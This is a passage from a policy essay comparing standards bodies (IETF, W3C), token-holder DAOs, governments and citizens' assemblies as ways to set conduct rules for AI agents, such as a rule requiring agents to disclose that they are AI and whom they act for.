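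People outside the membership can comment, and a working group can invite an expert who pays nothing. An individual can also file a formal objection to a decision. If the W3C's staff can't settle the objection, a council made up mainly of those senior leaders hears it and publishes its reasons.

The W3C has one advantage over the IETF for a conduct rule. Its council must rule on a contested objection in writing, so it takes open responsibility for the choice, whereas an IETF chair is supposed to find that the group has already chosen. But at the W3C the tenants' association would have to pay for a vote, which each of the companies opposing it could easily afford, while at the IETF neither side would have a vote.

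### What the defeat of OSI proves

The IETF's supporters often cite TCP/IP's victory over OSI. According to Bucknall and colleagues, delegates from national bodies negotiated the text in OSI's committees. The IETF has no national delegations or government seats, which spares it some of the bargaining that made OSI so complex.

That is a real gain, but the slogan about running code oversimplifies the history. The specifications of TCP and IP date from September 1981, and the IETF began only in January 1986, so its procedures did not produce the original design. Adoption was not always voluntary either. On 1 January 1983 the ARPANET, which the US Department of Defense funded, permanently disabled the older protocol, leaving its users with TCP/IP. Universities were already relying on TCP/IP while OSI's committees were still negotiating. OSI did not vanish entirely, however, and the format of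 the certificates that secure websites today descends from it.

The lesson also fits conduct rules badly. Under the rules in Salz and Bradner, a specification needs two independent, interoperating implementations to reach the highest level, Internet Standard, but usually none to reach the level below. Statements of principle go into a separate series, Best Current Practice, which has no trial stage because such rules generally make sense only if everyone applies them in full at once. A conduct rule would most naturally go into that series, so it would skip the test that is supposed to make the IETF better than a committee of delegates, unless its drafters chose to test it anyway.

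### The disclosure amendment at the IETF

The tenants' association couldn't ask the IETF to rewrite MCP, because under Salz and Bradner's rules a working group can develop an outside specification only if its original developer has handed over control of changes. The association could instead propose a free-standing Best Current Practice for agents on the internet, which the maintainers of MCP, A2A and other protocols could then adopt. This would partly solve the scope problem it met at MCP, since the IETF deals with any convention "used in or by the Internet", though an ordinary phone call might still fall outside.

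The association could post the draft in an afternoon, but finding a working group would take longer. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) describes IETF groups working on publishers' preferences about AI and on how bots authenticate themselves to websites, but neither group is responsible for deciding what an agent must tell a person. The association would need the steering group to charter a new group, or an area director to sponsor the draft.

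Once the discussion started, it would probably improve the text a good deal. If a women's refuge sent one email pointing out that an agent acting for someone in hiding would reveal her name to anyone who asked, the group would have to address that before going further, even if the refuge never wrote again. The group might let an agent name the company that runs it instead of the user, which would also help the buyer assembling plots of land. Engineers could also test the rule on a chain of agents. The IETF is at its best in this kind of discussion, and MCP's maintainers probably would not guarantee the same email an answer.

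Companies that profit from agents passing as human would find it harder to get their way under rough consensus than they might in a vote. If they told 100 employees to write in, the chair would ask each one for a reason. But this protection against vote stuffing would also limit the public's influence, because the chair would have to treat 100,000 tenants the same way. The tenants' messages might show how strongly people feel about being deceived, and the group should consider that evidence, but the number of messages wouldn't settle anything.

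Suppose everyone agrees except on whether to exempt people who secretly test landlords for discrimination. Both sides understand each other, and neither has made a mistake. The chair would have to decide whether the group had answered the objection, but there is no technical answer to whether catching a dishonest landlord justifies deceiving an honest one. An appeal wouldn't help much, because the grounds for challenging a working group are that it failed to consider someone's views or made a serious technical error, and it would have done neither.

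### Expertise without a mandate

The obvious objection is that IETF engineers know a great deal about protocols but have no special right to decide how machines should treat people. The IETF's own rules do little to answer this. Salz and Bradner mention the need to consider "the interests of all of the affected parties", but the steering group reviews a draft for technical quality and clarity, the IAB has the last word on "technical merit", and nobody has to ask whether the people affected accept the result.

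The best-known reply comes from Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance. In *Protocol Politics* (2009), a study of the internet addressing standard IPv6, she argued that protocol designers settle public questions whether or not they mean to. One early method of generating IPv6 addresses included an identifier from the user's hardware, which could have let others track a laptop from one network to the next. Engineers who devised an alternative were deciding how much privacy people would have. On this view, it is too late to keep engineers out of social questions, so they should decide them in the open, with a public record and a right of appeal.

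The reply shows that engineers have this power, but not that they have a right to it. The IPv6 case was also easy, because engineers knew better than anyone how an address could identify its owner, and few users wanted strangers to track them. With the disclosure amendment, the people affected want different things, and nobody can decide whose wishes should give way just by knowing how agents work.

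The reply does refute a cruder form of the objection, that a standards body should deal only with message formats. The IETF has published ethical guidelines among its RFCs, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, and someone has to specify how an agent asks and answers the disclosure question. If a legislature or another body with a mandate had already decided who must disclose what, the IETF would be a very good place to work out how agents should make those disclosures.

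The IETF's participants do have a mandate for their own conduct rules. In February 2026 the steering group approved a Best Current Practice on moderating the IETF's discussions (IETF, *Protocol Action*, 2026). Anyone subject to those rules was by definition taking part in the IETF, and could have argued about them on its mailing lists. Most people who get a call from a removal firm's AI agent have never heard of the IETF, so its open mailing lists do little for them.

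## The case for token-holder votes

A tenants' association that can't afford to join the W3C and has no engineers to send to the IETF could still buy votes in a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) within minutes. A DAO records its decisions on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep synchronized, and often uses programs to carry them out automatically. Most DAOs issue governance tokens that people can buy and sell, and each token normally carries one vote.

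Token holders already control several widely used lending and exchange services on Ethereum. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that DAO treasuries hold more than $30 billion. A DAO for agents' conduct remains hypothetical, since no DAO controls MCP, A2A or ERC-8004.

### The advocates' argument

Unlike a platinum seat at the Agentic AI Foundation, a governance token is for sale on the open market. Any newcomer, whether Huawei or a tenant, can buy one without permission from incumbents or anyone else.

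Anyone can also recount an on-chain vote by downloading the balances and ballots, whereas two reasonable IETF chairs might read the same discussion differently. The ledger lists accounts rather than names, so a recount can confirm the total without revealing who cast the votes.

A program can also carry out the result of a token-holder vote without waiting for a manager to approve it. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, collected the governance records of five large DAOs up to June 2025. By their counts, 1,521 of the 1,548 proposals queued for execution had been carried out. If the tenants' association won such a vote, Anthropic or Google could campaign against the result but couldn't cancel it.

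That guarantee depends on how the DAO works, and three arrangements let someone overrule the voters. Some DAOs vote on a centralized website to avoid transaction fees, and Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) warn in *Slaying the Dragon* that a DAO may then not honour the result. In other DAOs a trusted party schedules the execution, and some let a small group veto proposals as a defence against attacks.

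Advocates also like that voters have money at stake. A holder who approves a foolish change may see the token's price fall, so holders have a reason to read the proposal first. Balietti and colleagues describe how lending and exchange services handed out tokens in 2020, turning their users into stakeholders. Curve, an exchange, goes further and gives more votes to people who lock up their tokens for longer, so they can't sell right after voting.

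### A vote under Compound's design

Compound is a lending service on Ethereum, and holders of its COMP token vote on how it runs. Uniswap's DAO and several others use voting programs based on Compound's Governor. Suppose a DAO has 10 million tokens, settings similar to those Compound used for years, and a proposal to spend $200,000 on a security audit.

1. **Proposal threshold.** The proposer needs 25,000 votes behind them. They submit a description together with the exact instructions that a program will run if the proposal passes, in this case a payment to the auditor.
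2. **Delay.** Nothing happens for two days, which gives people time to read the proposal.
3. **Snapshot.** When the delay ends, the program fixes how many votes each account has. Anyone who buys tokens after that can't use them on this proposal.
4. **Voting period.** Accounts have three days to vote for, against or abstain. One large account casts 250,000 votes in favour and twelve small ones add 180,000, while another large account casts 310,000 against.
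5. **Quorum.** The proposal needs more votes for than against, and under Compound's version of a quorum it also needs at least 400,000 in favour. It passes by 430,000 to 310,000. If the small accounts had brought only 140,000 votes, it would still have led by 390,000 to 310,000, but it would have failed.
6. **Timelock.** The program holds the decision for two more days, so that people who dislike it can withdraw their money first.
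7. **Execution.** Anyone can now trigger the payment, and no treasurer has to sign it.

The whole process takes about a week, far less than at the IETF, partly because it leaves discussion out of the required steps. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that forum debates and trial polls usually come first, but mostly by custom, and the on-chain vote is often the only required step. The holder of the 310,000 opposing votes might have found a serious flaw in the audit contract. An IETF chair would have to make the group address that objection, but the Governor program only compares vote totals.

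### Voting through a delegate

Few people want to study every proposal, so many DAOs let holders assign their votes to a delegate. The holder keeps the tokens and can still sell them. On Compound, even holders who want to cast their own votes must first name their own account as the delegate.

Delegation helps small holders most when they have a common cause. Someone with 100 tokens can't propose anything in the invented DAO, but if 250 such people delegate to the tenants' association, it reaches the 25,000-token threshold for proposals without buying any tokens. They can also move their votes elsewhere if the association disappoints them, although a change after the snapshot won't affect the current proposal.

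Token holders don't always choose delegates who share their views. Messias and Ide used language models to identify holders' priorities from their posts in DAO forums, compared these with the records of the holders' delegates, and found frequent mismatches. They partly blame Tally, a website where many holders pick a delegate, because by default it lists the delegates with the most votes first. They propose matching holders with delegates by interest, as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat helps voters find a suitable party.

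Delegation also weakens the argument that voters have money at stake. A delegate may control far more votes than their own tokens carry, and so may lose little if a bad decision lowers the token's price. Feichtinger and colleagues note that most delegates are publicly known, at least by a pseudonym, and have a reputation to protect. That gives them a reason to behave well, but advocates of token voting usually point to a financial one.

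### ERC-8004 has no token vote

ERC-8004, the proposed standard for agents' identities and reputations, is not an example of token-holder voting, although Wang and Zhang call its process a "permissionless DAO" and compare it with A2A's company committee. They report that the process involves no formal votes. Owning ether, Ethereum's own currency, doesn't give anyone a say in the text either.

ERC-8004 is an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, and EIP-1 sets out how such proposals advance. An author posts a draft, discusses it in public, and moves it through review and a last call for objections to final status. Editors check that the text is complete and properly formatted, but they don't judge whether the idea is good. A proposal that nobody works on for a long time becomes "stagnant", and its author can withdraw it.

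EIP-1 mentions rough consensus, but Wang and Zhang (2026) explain in *Revisiting Sustainability by Design in AI Protocol Governance* that this provision concerns Core proposals, which change Ethereum itself. The developers of Ethereum's main software settle these proposals in regular meetings. ERC-8004 is a convention for applications, and anyone can build on it, whatever its formal status.

Another standard shows how much this leaves to the authors. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines security checks for agents registered under ERC-8004. During the last call, another developer objected that the text gave no dependable way to determine the format of a result or find some of the data it needed. Leigh Cronian replied in the forum thread *ERC-8126* that these questions belonged in a follow-up, and the standard became final without a vote. The objector then argued that locking the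 core text first would make the follow-up harder. Whether or not that is right, at the IETF someone other than the author would have had to judge it.

ERC-8004's registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, while its text was still a draft. The text remained a draft in March. Later that year, after ERC-8126 had become final, Leigh Cronian confirmed that ERC-8004 had not advanced and that people were still refining its registry for independent checks. ERC-8126 is therefore a final standard that depends on an unfinished one, and developers have built on both.

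Anyone may join the discussion, but a few people contribute much of it. Wang and Zhang found that the three most active contributors accounted for 32.3% of the interactions over ERC-8004, compared with 14.9% for the top three in A2A. One of the three for ERC-8004 was Marco De Rossi of MetaMask, a co-author of the standard.

The disclosure amendment could easily enter this process. In May 2026 a developer posted draft rules on Ethereum's discussion forum under which agents would declare what blockchain data they read and should get human approval before transferring money. The tenants' association could do the same. It would have to either persuade ERC-8004's authors to change their draft or write a separate standard. Once a proposal is final, EIP-1 allows little beyond corrections and clarifications, so later amendments generally need a new document. This protects a good conduct rule from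 being quietly deleted, but developers can still ignore it.

### Buterin's case against coin voting

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, is one of the best-known critics of token voting. In the 2021 essay *Moving Beyond Coin Voting Governance*, Buterin argues that a few large holders can coordinate more easily than thousands of small ones, and that token voting favours holders over everyone else who depends on a project. A user who owns no tokens has no vote, however much a decision harms them.

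Buterin's other argument is that people can separate a governance token's voting right from its financial interest. The token combines the two so that those with power also bear the consequences. But someone can borrow tokens, vote with them and return them without losing anything if the price falls. A holder can also sell the vote and keep the token.

A simple calculation shows why selling might make sense. Suppose tokens in the invented DAO cost $20 each, which would value all 10 million at $200 million, close to the $186 million that Messias and Ide give for Compound in March 2026. A holder has 100 tokens, worth $2,000. A harmful proposal would halve the price and cost that holder $1,000, but the chance that these 100 votes decide the result is perhaps one in 10,000. The expected cost of voting the wrong way is therefore

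$1,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 cents

A bribe of $1 is ten times that amount. An attacker who paid $1 each to 4,000 such holders would spend $4,000 and get 400,000 votes, enough for the quorum. If the proposal passed, those holders would lose a total of $4 million.

Real attackers would have more trouble, since they'd need to find 4,000 willing sellers without alarming everyone else, and some people would refuse on principle. But holders can still help to wreck something they own while each acts sensibly and without meaning any harm.

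### Repairs and what they assume

Buterin suggests limiting what token votes can decide, and also basing votes on something other than tokens. Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped develop, lets people show how strongly they care about a question by casting extra votes on it, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last. One vote takes one credit, two take four, and ten take 100. DAOs usually adapt this by giving an account with T tokens √T votes. Someone with 10,000 tokens then has 100 votes and someone with 100 tokens has 10, so a hundredfold advantage in tokens becomes a tenfold advantage in votes.

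The trouble is that one person can open many accounts. If a holder splits T tokens equally among k accounts, the total number of votes is

k × √(T/k) = √(kT)

Under quadratic voting, a holder who splits 10,000 tokens evenly among 100 accounts gets 1,000 votes instead of 100. With one token in each of 10,000 accounts, they get 10,000 votes, the same as under ordinary token voting, while honest holders get far fewer. Quadratic voting therefore needs a reliable way to tell people apart. It also needs voters to act independently, because a rich holder could give tokens to friends and tell them how to vote.

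Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives tried quadratic voting in 2019 to rank spending bills, giving each lawmaker 100 credits. It produced a clear ranking, with an equal-pay bill at the top. But everyone knew who the lawmakers were, so the trial didn't test the method's main weakness, which is that one person can gain extra influence by using multiple accounts. Gitcoin, which uses a related formula to distribute grants for open-source software, did face this problem and built an identity-checking system in response.

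Identity systems try to give each person one vote. Proof of Humanity requires applicants to submit a video and have someone already registered vouch for them, and it lets others challenge suspected duplicates. World ID scans people's irises. Both have shown that large groups can enrol without government papers, but they require sensitive information. Kenya suspended World's enrolment in 2023, and Spain's data protection agency ordered a halt in 2024. A woman hiding from a former partner has good reason not to publish a video of her face just to vote on whether agents may reveal her name. Even a perfect identity check can't show whether someone is voting freely or renting out the account.

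Giving each registered agent one vote instead would be much worse, because whoever registered the most software would decide the result. ASPERN, which tracks blockchain activity, counted about 2.36 million ERC-8004 registrations in late November 2026. Only 279 of the 2,088 agent hosts it tested responded successfully, and ten addresses had written 34% of all the agent ratings it read.

Optimism, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records them there, has two voting chambers. Holders of its OP token vote in the Token House. The Citizens' House began with one vote for each selected person, and members can't sell their membership. The citizens distribute rewards to useful projects, and Optimism later let them veto some technical upgrades that the Token House had approved. The design relies on the chambers having different interests and on a fair way to choose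 the citizens.

Optimism has shown that a DAO can trust a chamber without tradable votes to distribute money. In the reward round that ended in January 2024, fewer than 150 citizens divided 30 million OP among 501 projects. That was too many to examine properly, and in the next round citizens mostly voted on which measures of success should count instead of judging projects one by one. For conduct rules, choosing the citizens remains the harder problem. Optimism's organizers could look for people who knew the network and its software, but nobody has an obvious way to choose citizens to represent everyone an agent might telephone.

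### The disclosure amendment in an agent-norms DAO

Suppose the invented DAO kept a shared set of conduct rules for agents. The tenants' association would need 25,000 votes to propose the disclosure amendment. Buying that many tokens at $20 each would cost $500,000, so the association would probably look for supporters to delegate their votes to it. Its proposal would contain the new rule and an instruction to replace the stored text.

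The DAO might record the vote using the Agent Collective Decision Framework (ERC-8436), a draft standard for votes and appeals in groups of people, programs and AI agents. The draft entered Ethereum's repository in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards*. Allowing appeals would improve on Compound's design, though the DAO would still have to decide who could vote and who would hear appeals.

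The women's refuge could warn on the forum that the amendment would expose people in hiding. If enough token holders read the warning and cared, they might vote the amendment down and wait for a better version. Otherwise, it could pass with the flaw still in it.

Suppose the association has lined up 430,000 votes. A company whose agents sell more when customers think they are human could spend $10 million or more on 500,000 tokens before the snapshot, vote the amendment down, and then sell the tokens. Its net cost would be the trading fees and any fall in the token's price. The association's supporters would see exactly how they had lost, but their only recourse would be to find more votes.

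If the amendment passed, a program would replace the text after the timelock. The program couldn't make the removal firm's agent tell the tenant the truth, and it would have no access to the phone call. The DAO might require companies to leave a deposit and take money from those that broke the rule, but someone would first have to investigate the complaint and decide whom to believe. A program can make payments automatically because the money is on the blockchain, but most of an agent's conduct happens elsewhere. Opponents could also propose deleting the rule the next day and complete the process in about a week.

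### Why owning a token would give anyone authority

Feichtinger and colleagues report that governance tokens usually go first to a project's early users, developers and investors. In an agent-norms DAO, these would mostly be companies that build agents, their backers, and enthusiasts. Someone who only gets a call from an agent wouldn't count as an early user. After the launch, anyone can buy tokens, and the people with the most reason to buy them are those who expect to profit from the rules.

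Advocates can reply that shareholders run companies in much the same way, and few people think this illegitimate. But shareholders mainly vote on the affairs of something they own. If they decided that their company's agents should pose as humans, the vote would bind the managers but give the people deceived no reason to accept it. Similarly, buying a token may give the buyer good reason to accept the DAO's decisions, but it doesn't mean that people who never bought one have consented to them.

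Letting anyone buy tokens doesn't help much either. The tenant would have to pay for a say in whether machines may lie to her, and a landlord with 1,000 times as much to spend could buy 1,000 times as many votes. The DAO could give tokens away to the public, but people short of money would have the most reason to sell them. Banning sales would end the token market, and the DAO would then need one of the identity systems described above.

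Having money at stake may even lead voters to the wrong decision. If honest disclosure made people hang up on agents, demand for the agents and the token's price might both fall, giving holders a financial reason to reject the amendment. If disclosure made people trust agents more, the price might rise and holders might approve the amendment. In both cases, the tenant's interest in not being deceived would influence the vote only to the extent that it affected the price.

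A token vote is easier to defend when the holders are deciding about their own property. They could reasonably vote on how to spend a common treasury or how large a deposit each member company should leave, because the losses from a mistake would fall mostly on the holders themselves.

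## The case for governments and affected publics

A tenant who gets a call from a removal firm's agent has probably never bought a governance token or written to an IETF mailing list, but in a democracy she can usually vote. That is the simplest argument for letting governments decide on conduct rules, since voters can replace the people who make the laws. Laws also bind people and companies that never agreed to them, whereas a foundation, standards body or DAO can't impose a rule on a company that would rather leave.

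Other advocates want the people affected to decide more directly. An election every few years gives voters almost no influence over a question as narrow as what an agent must disclose, so these advocates would convene an assembly of a cross-section of the public to study it. An assembly can also advise a legislature, so the two approaches can be combined.

### What the US initiative can compel

The US government has so far relied on encouragement. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched a programme on agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: to help industry develop standards and strengthen US leadership in international standards bodies, to support open-source protocols for agents, and to advance research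 on agent security and identity.

NIST can bring companies together, publish guidelines and do research. It isn't a regulator, so it can't order MCP's maintainers to adopt the disclosure amendment or fine a company whose agents pose as human. It accepted comments on agents' identity and authorization until 2 April. The tenants' association could have sent one, but the announcement gives commenters no vote on the outcome.

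Voluntary guidance can still acquire some force. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises institutions to engage with the standards early, before they influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions. If federal agencies refused to buy agents that conceal whom they act for, builders might change the product for everyone. The federal requirement for encrypted websites helped in a similar way.

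NIST's priorities also depend on who is in office. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, and the new initiative's goals include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". An elected government is entitled to set such goals, but a tenant in Kenya may get calls from American-built agents too, and she can't vote in American elections.

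### How private standards gain legal force in the EU

The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, but it leaves much of the technical detail to private bodies. For high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, the Act sets general requirements, and harmonised standards then translate them into something an engineer can follow:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards organizations to write standards for particular legal requirements.
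2. A committee drafts them. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21, which belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies.
3. If the Commission accepts a finished standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

The standards are voluntary, as the compliance site agentliability-eu.pages.dev points out, but a company that uses its own method has to show that the method satisfies the law. Most companies will probably use the standards because that is easier. This gives the committee a good deal of influence over what the law means in practice and makes it a tempting target for capture. The public still has more control over these standards than over MCP, because elected legislators set the requirements and the Commission can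 refuse a standard that doesn't meet them.

The arrangement has been slow. The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Parliament voted in June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the rules until December 2027. Systems built into regulated products as safety components have until August 2028. The postponement became law nine days before the rules were due to apply, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records. People whose job applications are rejected by stand-alone systems therefore lost 16 months of protection.

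This episode is reasonable evidence that governments are too slow to regulate AI, although the private committee caused part of the delay. The European Commission also found delays by governments in choosing the national authorities and the bodies that assess compliance.

### A standards body with penalties

In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies joined the G7 leaders at their summit in Evian, France. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer, but including governments and civil society alongside the companies and making the resulting rules enforceable. It argues that a standard without enforcement would be only a suggestion.

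Brookings wants this body to set "behavioral standards" as well as technical ones. Most of its examples concern how AI companies treat other businesses, including access to computing power, connections for application developers, and audits of the companies' conduct. The same body could consider the disclosure amendment, but the amendment would protect people who aren't customers of any AI company.

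The Brookings commentary cites two precedents, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The G7 set up FATF in 1989. It writes standards against money laundering and can blacklist countries that don't follow them. Central bankers founded the Basel Committee in 1974, although the commentary says G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis. The committee's relevant work is Basel III, the rules it agreed after the crisis, which national regulators enforce on banks.

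These cases show that an international standard can have real force without a world government. They are weaker precedents for public participation, because governments, central banks and regulators run both bodies. Many of the countries FATF can blacklist aren't members, so it affects people who never authorized it, as the German central bank does in Scharpf's example.

Enforcement was also easier in finance because a bank needs a licence, which a regulator can threaten to revoke. Anyone with a laptop and free software can run an agent.

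### Agents that no single authority governs

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examined this difficulty for the Australian government. They distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest, one organization runs all the agents and can change any of them. In a shared marketplace, several organizations accept common rules, so the operator could require disclosure and expel a company that did not comply. On the open internet, agents interact with unknown parties, and no central party has the authority to issue identities or order a shutdown.

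Commercial platforms can give credentials to their own agents, but people who host agents themselves have no comparable issuer, and nobody can make them use one. Reid and colleagues conclude that disclosure cannot be enforced under these conditions. If a business offered separate entrances for people and agents, an undeclared agent could use the one for people.

That is a good objection to relying on detection during a conversation, but a law can also be enforced afterwards. A removal firm has an address, employees and records. If the tenant later learned she had been talking to a machine, she could complain to a regulator with the power to inspect the firm. A fraudster running an agent from another country would be much harder to reach. The law would therefore work best against established companies that profit from agents passing as human, which are the main reason for having the rule.

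Governments could also supply things that no company has much reason to build. Reid and colleagues compare agent identity with the certificates that secure websites, which became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically. They suggest that a standards body with government funding may be best placed to organize something similar for agents, and report that none has done so. They also point out that if a fault spread among agents through a shared service, its operator might want to stop the whole service, but it is unclear whether the law would protect the operator from claims over the interruption. That is a legal question that a legislature could settle and engineers couldn't. However, Reid and colleagues deliberately make no policy recommendations, and their work doesn't commit the Australian government to anything.

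The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026), which grew out of a workshop with Brookings attended by 40 experts, sets out a similar agenda, including standard identifiers for agents, tests of how they behave together, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It also proposes using liability, insurance and procurement to reward good behaviour. The foundation's description of a follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), still leaves open which actors should be responsible for these measures, so experts seem to agree less on that question than on the measures themselves.

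Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* uses the law of the sea as a model for cross-border cooperation and suggests the Council of Europe's AI treaty as a starting point. The comparison is useful partly because it fails on registration. A merchant ship is registered in a country, which is responsible for supervising it, but most agents have no equivalent registration. A treaty that divided up responsibility for agents would therefore first need a way to establish which country each one belonged to.

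### The disclosure amendment through a regulator

The EU has already adopted something close to the disclosure amendment. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this requirement to agents and add that an agent must disclose the person it is acting for.

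The EU version is stricter in that the agent must identify itself as AI by the first interaction, whether or not anyone asks. For phone calls, the Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start and warns that a vague word such as "assistant" isn't enough. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will talk to people, it must design the agent to disclose that it is AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The Commission also suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could help people verify an agent's identity and authority. This fairly detailed work weakens the objection that officials lack the expertise to write rules for agents.

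Agence Europe's *European Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines on AI transparency obligations* reports that the Commission published a draft on 8 May and took comments until 3 June. A tenants' association could have taken part, but it would have had less than four weeks to respond, and officials would have decided what to do with its comments. The final text appeared on 20 July, ten weeks after the draft. That is fast for any public body, although legislators had adopted the AI Act two years earlier.

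The two halves of the rule also have different legal force. The duty to reveal that an agent is AI comes from the Act, while the duty to reveal whom it acts for appears in the guidelines, which are not binding. Commenting on the May draft, Conventus Law noted that the Act never uses the word "agent", and that the Commission had considered adding the concept through the law that postponed the high-risk rules but chose not to. A company punished for concealing its client could argue that the Commission had gone beyond the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the last word. The argument would have some merit, because officials decided the more contentious half of the rule without a vote by the elected Parliament.

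They also left the hardest cases unresolved. The Act exempts interactions where the use of AI is obvious and certain systems legally authorized to deal with crime. The Commission's paragraph on agents has no exception for a woman hiding from a former partner, and it doesn't explain whether the "person" is the user or the company running the agent. A charity secretly testing landlords for discrimination would probably fall outside the crime exception too. The refuge could lobby members of the Parliament or ask the Commission to revise its guidelines, and data protection law might help the woman in the meantime. These routes take time, but she has no court to turn to under MCP's rules.

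The law also applies to a provider in California if people use its agent's output in the EU, unless that use is incidental or unforeseeable. The provider might build disclosure into every copy of the agent, which would protect tenants in Brazil, or it might turn disclosure off outside Europe. Either way, Brazilians would have no vote on the rule. The EU duty excludes background exchanges between agents if the results aren't meant to reach a person, so it covers less than a rule that applied whenever one agent questioned another.

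### Public input so far

Governments may have the authority to make these rules but little public trust. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, in which elected representatives, civil servants and social media platforms were among the least trusted groups. Europeans tended to trust public institutions more than technology companies, while people in Asia tended to trust technology companies more, so a regulator that satisfied Europeans might not satisfy everyone else.

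An assembly chosen by lot is one alternative. Organizers typically invite people at random and then draw from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and other traits. The IETF also uses a lottery, but only among people who already take part in its work. Assembly members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. They don't need money or a campaign to get a seat, and a company can't lobby them years in advance because nobody knows who they will be.

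AI companies have tried related methods on their own rules. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered 1,000 people to draft a constitution, meaning a set of principles for training a model. In 2023, the participants, a roughly representative sample of American adults, proposed principles online and voted on each other's suggestions. The result overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution by about half. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public version but didn't use it for its products. In 2024, Anthropic chose one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, and added it to the constitution for its Claude models.

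OpenAI ran a broader exercise two years later. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes recruiting about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US, all of whom had to read English. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

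Participants saw answers that OpenAI had selected and didn't have to read the rules, so the 80% figure doesn't show that the public approved 80% of the rules. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from data about human preferences, so it might have matched people's choices even where the written rules were unclear.

OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, using a model to draft and test new wording for some of them. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. They had reasons for caution. For example, someone ranking a single answer about politics has little reason to consider what would happen if a campaign used the same permission to target millions of voters. But OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether it had understood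 them. OpenAI also warned that changes to its most fundamental rules were the least likely to be adopted.

A Stanford forum in November 2025 dealt more directly with how agents should behave. It brought together 503 people, whom the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes as nationally representative samples of the United States and India. Participants talked in small groups, questioned experts and received briefing materials that outside academics and non-profits had checked for balance. They were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

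Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants "consistently prioritized being informed when interacting with an AI agent". That is good evidence of support for the first half of the disclosure amendment, at least in two countries. It doesn't show whether participants also support the second half, on whom the agent acts for. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in the project, but their published accounts don't commit them to changing anything. Of the six, only Microsoft holds a platinum seat at the Agentic AI Foundation or a vote on A2A's committee.

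### The disclosure amendment in an assembly

Suppose an independent organizer drew 150 people by lot from several countries to consider the disclosure amendment. The tenants' association, the women's refuge and the companies would check the briefing materials before the assembly met. Engineers would explain the problem of tracing a user through a chain of agents. Members would then divide into small groups. According to Democracy Technologies, Stanford's online platform puts 8 to 12 people in each room, has them click a button when they want to speak, and costs much less than meeting in person.

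The members could decide whose interests should give way, a question an IETF chair couldn't answer. They might require an agent always to admit that it is a machine, but let it describe its user as "a private individual" while the company keeps the user's name in case a court requests it. That would protect the woman in hiding unless the company's records leaked. They might also allow a charity to test landlords secretly if a public body had approved the test. Engineers could then work out how to implement these rules, so members wouldn't need to know how to write a protocol.

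A lottery may still miss the people with most at stake. If one adult in 500 were hiding from a violent former partner, the chance that a random group of 150 would include none of them is

(1 − 1/500)^150 ≈ 0.74

The refuge would need to give evidence, because about three times out of four nobody in the room would have that experience. Organizers could also reserve seats for people who have it, but then somebody would have to decide which groups deserved seats.

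An assembly could cross borders more easily than a legislature can. Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law reports that more than 6,300 people from 32 countries joined a single deliberation about the metaverse. A group of 150 would be much cheaper, but it would have only a few members from each country. Organizers could at least check whether the discussion had changed people's minds by comparing participants with control groups. Stanford did this in October 2025, when it asked 202 people across the US and 52 in Colorado to consider Colorado's AI law, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

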